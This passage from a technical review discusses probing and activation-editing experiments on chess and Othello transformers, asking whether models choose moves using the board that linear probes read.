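| Artificial positions with 2–4 rooks and 3–15 knights | 90.2% |

All four illegal moves on the unfamiliar puzzles moved a pinned piece. Move-text models may therefore make some of their errors in strange positions because they misapply the rules, even when they represent the piece positions correctly. The percentages aren't comparable with Balogh and Jelasity's, because Mészáros and colleagues tested single moves with no opponent searching for errors.

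### Tracking the full game state

Walker and Lyons designed *Chess-World-Model* to test how well a network tracks the game state without requiring it to choose a move. They trained networks on 10 million Lichess games to output the full state after each move, using the correct state as the label. The results therefore show how well a network can track the state when trained to do so, but can't show whether a board representation emerges from predicting moves.

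The test sets contain 10,000 human games and 10,000 random ones. Random games are much longer, so Walker and Lyons also cut each random game to the length of one of the human games. All 1,968 moves in the random games also appear in the training data, but the random games use them in unfamiliar positions.

The study compared a transformer with three recent recurrent networks. The table gives the share of states in which all 75 labels were correct. "Random" means random games cut to the length of human games.

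| Network | 3 million parameters, human | 3 million, random | 8 million, human | 8 million, random | 35–43 million, human | 35–43 million, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 26.69% | 12.38% | 74.44% | 39.10% | 99.96% | 97.38% |
| SLiCE | 41.23% | 19.44% | 96.57% | 74.65% | 99.95% | 96.60% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 49.47% | 23.68% | 99.12% | 88.43% | 99.96% | 98.71% |
| Mamba-3 | 51.97% | 26.47% | 98.13% | 81.62% | 99.99% | 99.03% |

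At the largest size, all four networks got between 99.95% and 99.99% of states exactly right on human games, and between 96.60% and 99.03% on random games of equal length. The difference was much larger over whole games. The transformer tracked 99.6% of human games without error but only 76.6% of random ones.

Memorised games don't explain the high scores on human games. About 17% of the human test positions followed a sequence of moves that also appeared in training, but the largest networks still got at least 99.93% of states right when Walker and Lyons left those positions out. The networks could still be relying on familiar arrangements of pieces.

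The recurrent networks clearly beat the transformer at the two smaller sizes, unlike the LSTM that Toshniwal and colleagues tested. That LSTM was much smaller than the transformer it was compared with and was trained to predict moves, whereas Walker and Lyons compared newer designs at similar sizes and trained them on the board itself. The recurrent networks' advantage shrinks as the models get larger. The largest transformer did slightly better than SLiCE on the random games, though each result comes from a single training run.

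In the uncut random games, accuracy fell steeply as the games went on. The largest transformer got 99.99% of states exactly right in the first 20 moves, 72.8% between moves 240 and 260, and almost none after move 400. Even then, 96% of its individual labels were correct, so most of these states had only a few wrong labels.

Some of those labels are move counters, which the model doesn't need to locate pieces. Gated DeltaNet got the whole board right in 87.4% of states from the uncut games, but both counters right in only 65.9%. Human games rarely reach high move numbers, so the low counter accuracy may be another case of a network failing on lengths absent from its training data. The transformer was less accurate on the board, getting all 64 squares right in 81.3% of states.

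## Testing whether the model uses the board the probe reads

Researchers disagree about whether chess models choose their moves from the board that a linear probe reads. The edits by Karvonen and by Davis and colleagues suggest that the models do, since about 90% of the edited models' output is legal on the altered board. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the probed board has no causal role in most of their models. They base this on an attack against the probe, a comparison of gradients, the effect of joint probes, and a check of illegal moves against the probe's board.

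The two sides also tested different layers. The edits work best in the middle layers, while Balogh and Jelasity's probes read only the last layer.

### Attacking the probe

If the model chooses its moves from the board that the probe reads, an opponent who makes that board wrong should also make the model play illegally. Balogh and Jelasity test this with an attack that plays White. For each legal move *a*, it computes

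score(*a*) = *L*(*s*, *a*)

where *L* is the probe's penalty, measured against the true board after the game so far, *s*, and the move *a*. The attack plays the move with the highest score, which steers the game towards positions that the probe misreads. Balogh and Jelasity checked that the probe's error does rise during these games.

The models failed less often than one would expect if they relied on the probe's board. The Lichess next-token model failed in about 6% of games from ordinary openings and 10.7% of games against random legal moves. The model trained on 10 million random games failed in 54.1% and 67.3%, respectively. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the link between the probe's board and the legality of the model's moves is weak.

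But these totals include wrongly predicted endings and breakdowns in very long games, which may have little to do with the board. They also are not adjusted for how many moves the model had to make. The next table gives the figures for the model trained on 10 million random games. The last column divides the share of games with an illegal move by the average number of moves the model made.

| How the opponent chooses | Games with an illegal move | Average moves after the opening | Illegal moves per 100 by the model |
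|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely illegal reply | 44.5% | 51.5 | 1.7 |
| Largest probe error | 13.4% | 43.9 | 0.61 |
| Least likely legal move | 25.6% | 96.7 | 0.53 |
| Most likely legal move | 6.0% | 46.7 | 0.26 |
| Random legal move | 9.3% | 106.5 | 0.17 |

Measured this way, attacking the probe produces illegal moves about 3.5 times as often as playing at random. It also produces them more often than random play against all 12 models trained on random games, by factors of 1.2 to 3.5. The comparison is rough because the games end at different stages, but it doesn't support the claim that misleading the probe has little effect on legality.

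If the model makes illegal moves in positions that confuse the probe, that doesn't show that it uses the probe's board. Such positions are probably unusual in other ways, which could lead the model to misapply a rule. Choosing the least likely move, without using the probe, produces illegal moves almost as often. The Lichess result also still supports Balogh and Jelasity's conclusion, since even the total failure rate was lower than against random moves.

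### Gradients at the last layer

A gradient is the direction in which a small change to a vector raises a penalty fastest. Balogh and Jelasity took the last-layer vector *x* and computed one gradient for the probe's penalty and another for the next-token penalty. If both predictions relied on the same information in *x*, one might expect the two gradients to point in related directions. They measured the cosine distance between the gradients, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, and averaged it over 10,000 games for each model.

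The averages ranged from 0.966 to 1.000, so the gradients were almost perpendicular. Balogh and Jelasity infer that the two tasks rely on independent parts of the representation.

These distances correspond to cosines between 0 and 0.034. Two unrelated directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.036 of zero (1/√768 ≈ 0.036), so the gradients are about as similar as random directions. However, an average over many games is harder to explain by chance, because positive and negative cosines should mostly cancel out. The Lichess next-token model's 0.034 could reflect a weak but real connection, or a chance overlap involving a direction that many of the gradients share.

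Even exactly perpendicular gradients would say little about how the model chose its move. After the last layer, the only remaining step is to convert *x* into a score for each token. The two gradients are therefore

*g*(move) = Σ (*p*ₐ − *t*ₐ) *u*ₐ, summed over every token *a*

*g*(board) = Σ (*q*ₖ − *b*ₖ) *w*ₖ, summed over every piece or empty state *k* on every square

The vector *u*ₐ is what the model uses to score token *a*, and *w*ₖ contains the probe's weights for state *k*. The predicted probabilities are *p* and *q*, and their targets are *t* and *b*. The test compares the directions that determine the next token with those the probe uses to read pieces.

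Suppose a model computed the board by layer 7, used it to select a move in layers 8 to 11, and stored that move in separate directions. A probe could still read the board at layer 12, but the representation it read there would no longer affect the move. The gradients at that layer would be perpendicular even though the model had used the board to select every move.

Karvonen's single-layer edits fit this account. They worked well at layer 5 of the 8-layer model but had almost no effect at the last layer, so a researcher who tested only the last layer would have concluded that the board barely affected the model's moves.

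The next-token gradient can also fail to show that a model reads moves and pieces from the same directions. If the model's probabilities match how often players choose each token in a position, the differences *p* − *t* average to zero over the moves they might play, and so does the inner product of the two gradients. The board gradient has a similar problem when the probe is nearly perfect, because every *q* − *b* is close to zero and the gradient's direction depends on tiny errors. All three distances of 1.000 come from models whose joint probes classify 100.0% of squares correctly.

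Cosine similarity between two probes can be a poor guide to whether their vectors work alike, even when it is well above zero. *MetaOthello* (2026) studied transformers trained on mixtures of Othello and variants of its rules. The probe for standard Othello had only moderate cosine similarity to the probe for one variant, but the standard probe's vectors could edit boards in that variant with comparable accuracy.

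A more informative comparison would use the middle layers. Researchers could measure how the model's preference for a move responds to a very small edit along the probe's direction at each layer.

### Training with a joint probe

Balogh and Jelasity hoped that training a model together with a board probe would improve its representation of the board and make the model more sound. The probe could read the board almost perfectly in the models trained on the larger datasets. But in all six next-token models, the legal-move rate fell by 0.01 to 0.31 percentage points and perplexity rose slightly. The search for illegal replies still succeeded in 97.6% of games against the model trained on 10 million random games, compared with 97.2% without a joint probe.

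One reason may be that joint training rewards the model only for having a readable board at the last layer. If the middle layers already contain a usable board, the later layers only need to preserve it. If the model doesn't complete the board until the last layer, no layers remain that could use it to choose the next token. Attaching the probe to a middle layer would better test whether a clearer board leads to better moves.

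The joint probe also seems to have helped in one of the harder tests. The next table shows how often the Lichess next-token model failed after openings of 60 random moves.

| How the opponent chooses | Without a joint probe | With a joint probe |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely illegal reply | 86.4% | 79.7% |
| Random legal move | 49.5% | 34.3% |
| Least likely legal move | 37.4% | 29.4% |
| Most likely legal move | 35.1% | 21.7% |
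| Largest probe error | 24.5% | 15.4% |

The model with the joint probe did better against all five opponents, and did so again after 40 random moves. After 20 random moves, it did slightly worse against two of them. Each figure comes from 1,000 games, so a difference of 15 points is too large to be sampling error. It could still be due to chance variation in training, because Balogh and Jelasity trained only one model of each kind. They describe the effect of joint probes on soundness as negligible, which fits most of their results but not these.

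### Illegal moves on the probe's board

A model that applied the rules correctly to a wrong board would make moves that were illegal in the real position but legal on its own board. Balogh and Jelasity therefore took the illegal moves made under the probe attack and checked whether they were legal on the probe's board. These are the shares that were, for the next-token models:

| Training data | Frozen probe | Joint probe |
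|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 games | 38.6% | 36.5% |
| Random, 2 million | 27.9% | 10.7% |
| Random, 10 million | 14.4% | 5.1% |
| Millionbase, 500,000 | 30.5% | 25.8% |
| Stockfish, 8 million | 18.1% | 3.4% |
| Lichess, 16 million | 19.3% | 2.3% |

The table defines its figures as the paper's caption does. The paper's main text describes the same figures as the share of moves that are illegal on the probe's board, but that would contradict the conclusion the paper draws from them.

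For the Lichess model with a frozen probe, about 81% of the illegal moves were also illegal on the probe's board. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the probe's board usually matches the true position even when the model's move is illegal, so the attack must succeed for some reason other than misleading the probe.

That is a reasonable conclusion about the attack, but it doesn't show that the model doesn't use the board. A model could represent the board correctly and still misapply a rule, for example by moving a pinned piece. That move would be illegal on both boards.

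The figures for joint probes are also low partly by definition. If a probe reads every square correctly, its board matches the true board, so the model's illegal move is illegal on both. These cases show that a model can make an illegal move while its last-layer vector contains the correct position, but not whether earlier layers contained that position in time for the model to use it.

The frozen-probe figures need a baseline. In the position after 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.d4 h6, White has 36 legal moves out of the 1,968 that UCI can express. If a probe missed the pawn on g2, only two of the 1,932 illegal moves would become legal on its board, or about 0.1%. The model's illegal moves are more plausible than random ones, and a probe under attack may misread many squares, so the right baseline is probably much higher than 0.1%, though 19.3% could still be well above it. The model and the probe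 may often make the same mistake, either because the model uses the board the probe reads or because both depend on the same faulty information from earlier layers.

Researchers could estimate the baseline by taking plausible illegal moves that the model did not choose in the same positions and checking how often those moves are legal on the probe's board.

Balogh and Jelasity also compared whole sets of moves. They counted a move as accepted if the model gave it a probability of at least 1%, and measured the overlap between two sets by dividing the number of moves in both by the number in either. The legal moves on the probe's board matched those in the true position much better than the model's accepted moves did, especially with joint probes. Part of this gap comes from strategy, because a model can give a legal move a low probability if the move is bad. If a model represented the board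 perfectly but accepted only nine of the 36 legal moves in the position above, it would score 9/36, or 25%. The gap was smaller for models trained on random games or with the uniform objective, since their training does less to favor good moves.

### What an edit might change

A successful edit can also be interpreted in more than one way. Subtracting the vector for a pawn on c2 might remove the pawn from an internal board that the model uses for all its moves, or it might only make the model less likely to move that pawn. Either effect would prevent the move the researcher expected. Most moves by other pieces would be legal with or without the pawn, so a high legal-move rate on the altered board can't distinguish between the two.

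The moves that were legal only with the piece gone are better evidence of a shared board. They made up at least 6.6% of the total for Karvonen's larger model, but Karvonen does not report which pieces made them, or how often the model would make them in a real game where the piece was missing.

The example in which Davis and colleagues moved two black pawns is even harder to explain as suppression. All four vectors in the edit concerned Black's pawns, yet White's e4 pawn lost almost all of its probability. This should happen if the model checks whether White's pawn is blocked or can capture something. However, this is a single position, and the researchers do not report a control, such as an edit of the same length that moves two other black pawns.

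One result seems to count against a simple match between the probe's board and the model's. *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* reports that edits worked less well when they also added the probe's "empty" vector for the square. If the model used the same "empty" direction as the probe, adding this vector should have made the edits work better. The model may treat a square as empty when it finds no sign of a piece there. Or the extra vector may have made the edits too large.

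Othello provides a cleaner test because discs don't move. Changing a disc affects which other tiles a player can play on, so the edit can't succeed just by suppressing moves of the changed piece. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg changed one or more tiles in 1,000 test positions, choosing only changes that altered the set of legal moves. They then counted every legal move the model missed and every illegal move it accepted, using a threshold of 1%. The edits brought the average number of errors close to zero, even when they changed several tiles at once. But they tried many edit scales for each position, so the result shows how well an edit can work with a well-chosen scale.

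A similar chess experiment could test whether editing the position of one piece changes the model's moves across the whole board. In the six-move position above, moving Black's bishop from f8 to b4 would put White in check and reduce White's legal moves from 36 to seven. An edit could subtract the bishop's vector for f8 and add its vector for b4. If the model uses a shared board, it should stop making the other 29 moves, most of which involve pieces nowhere near b4. Models trained on random games or with the uniform objective would suit this test best because they give more of the legal moves a noticeable probability.

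Even if such an edit works, the model may use only part of the probe's direction. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a general language model. They started from a probe direction that affects the model's answers, then ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder by how closely each matched that direction and, separately, by how strongly the answer responded to small changes in each feature. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings, though that is more than the roughly two expected by chance.

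Tiwari and colleagues then removed features and counted how often the model's answer changed. Removing 16 features that ranked highly both for matching the probe and for affecting the answer changed 13% of answers. Removing 16 that matched the probe but weren't among those that most affected the answer changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Chess edits subtract the probe's whole direction, so their success doesn't show how much of that direction the model uses. This experiment would be hard to repeat in chess with current sparse autoencoders, which lose much of the information about the board.

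### Placebo directions

Davis and colleagues compared their edits with random vectors of the same length, which almost never changed the model's top choice. A placebo direction is a stricter control because, unlike a random vector, it represents a real property of the game, one that differs from the property under study but often occurs with it.

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, examines a chess transformer with 270 million parameters that receives the board as input and estimates the value of moves. A linear probe on the model could tell whether a position contained a piece pinned to its king far better than probes on the raw board, on an untrained model or with random labels. The researchers then took the difference between the average activations with and without a pin and changed the model's activations along this direction,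 which clearly changed its value estimates.

The placebo edit used a direction for a broader property, whether a king was in line with a bishop, rook or queen. This direction was nearly perpendicular to the pin direction, but editing along it at the same strength had a larger effect. The effect of the pin edit was therefore poor evidence that the model was using information about pins in particular. The edits often changed the model's value estimates but rarely changed the move it recommended. As in the move-text models, the edits had the most effect at a different layer from the one where the probe was most accurate.

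This model doesn't have to infer piece positions, so the result doesn't directly contradict the edits to move-text models. Those edits also have a much clearer effect on moves. But none of the published chess edits has been tested against a comparable placebo.

The most useful control would be to subtract a direction for the move the model is about to make. Karvonen and Davis et al. both remove a piece that the model is likely to move, so in the cases they test, "there is a pawn on c2" and "the next move starts on c2" are both true. Researchers could train a probe for the second property, remove its overlap with the first, and subtract it at the same strength. If this only stopped the pawn from moving, while the board edit also let other pieces use its square, that would be good evidence that the board edit changes more than the planned move.

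### Probes for legality

A board probe reads the position, but it doesn't show whether the model computes which moves are legal. *From States to Dynamics*, a study of Othello-GPT, trained probes for both the position and move legality. The researchers took 800 games and replaced a move with an illegal one at various points. The legal and illegal versions differed in only one token, so a probe could not succeed by recognising the stage of the game or the preceding moves.

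A linear probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A board probe on vectors from the same layer classified 99.4% of squares correctly. These figures are not directly comparable, because a legality probe makes one judgment about a move, while a board probe classifies 64 squares, many of which are easy to guess.

A second legality probe also had to identify which rule an illegal move broke: playing on an occupied tile, failing to enclose an opposing disc, or making a move that only the opponent could make. Its accuracy was 77.6%, and it did worst on occupied tiles, with an F1 score of 0.64. This is surprising because the board probe can easily read whether a tile is occupied. The reason may be that the legality probe reads the vector after the move, when the tile is occupied whether or not the move was legal. The probe therefore needs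 information about the tile's state before the move.

The study shows that information about legality is present after a move, but not that the model uses it to choose moves. The researchers leave causal tests to future work, including tests of whether changing the activations could push the model towards each kind of illegal move.

A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no comparable legality probe for a transformer trained on chess notation. The closest is the probe for a legal en passant capture described earlier, which covers only one rare type of move. A more general probe could classify possible moves as legal or illegal before the model outputs one. In the six-move position, it should classify f1e2 as legal and f1g2 as illegal, because White's own pawn is on g2.

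Researchers could then remove the g2 pawn with an edit in a middle layer and check whether the output of a legality probe in a later layer changes for f1g2. This would test whether the model recomputes legality from the edited board, even for moves it would be unlikely to play. If the probe's output changed but the model's moves did not, the model would be computing legality without using it to choose moves. If only the moves changed, the edit would probably be affecting them through something other than the legality information the probe reads.
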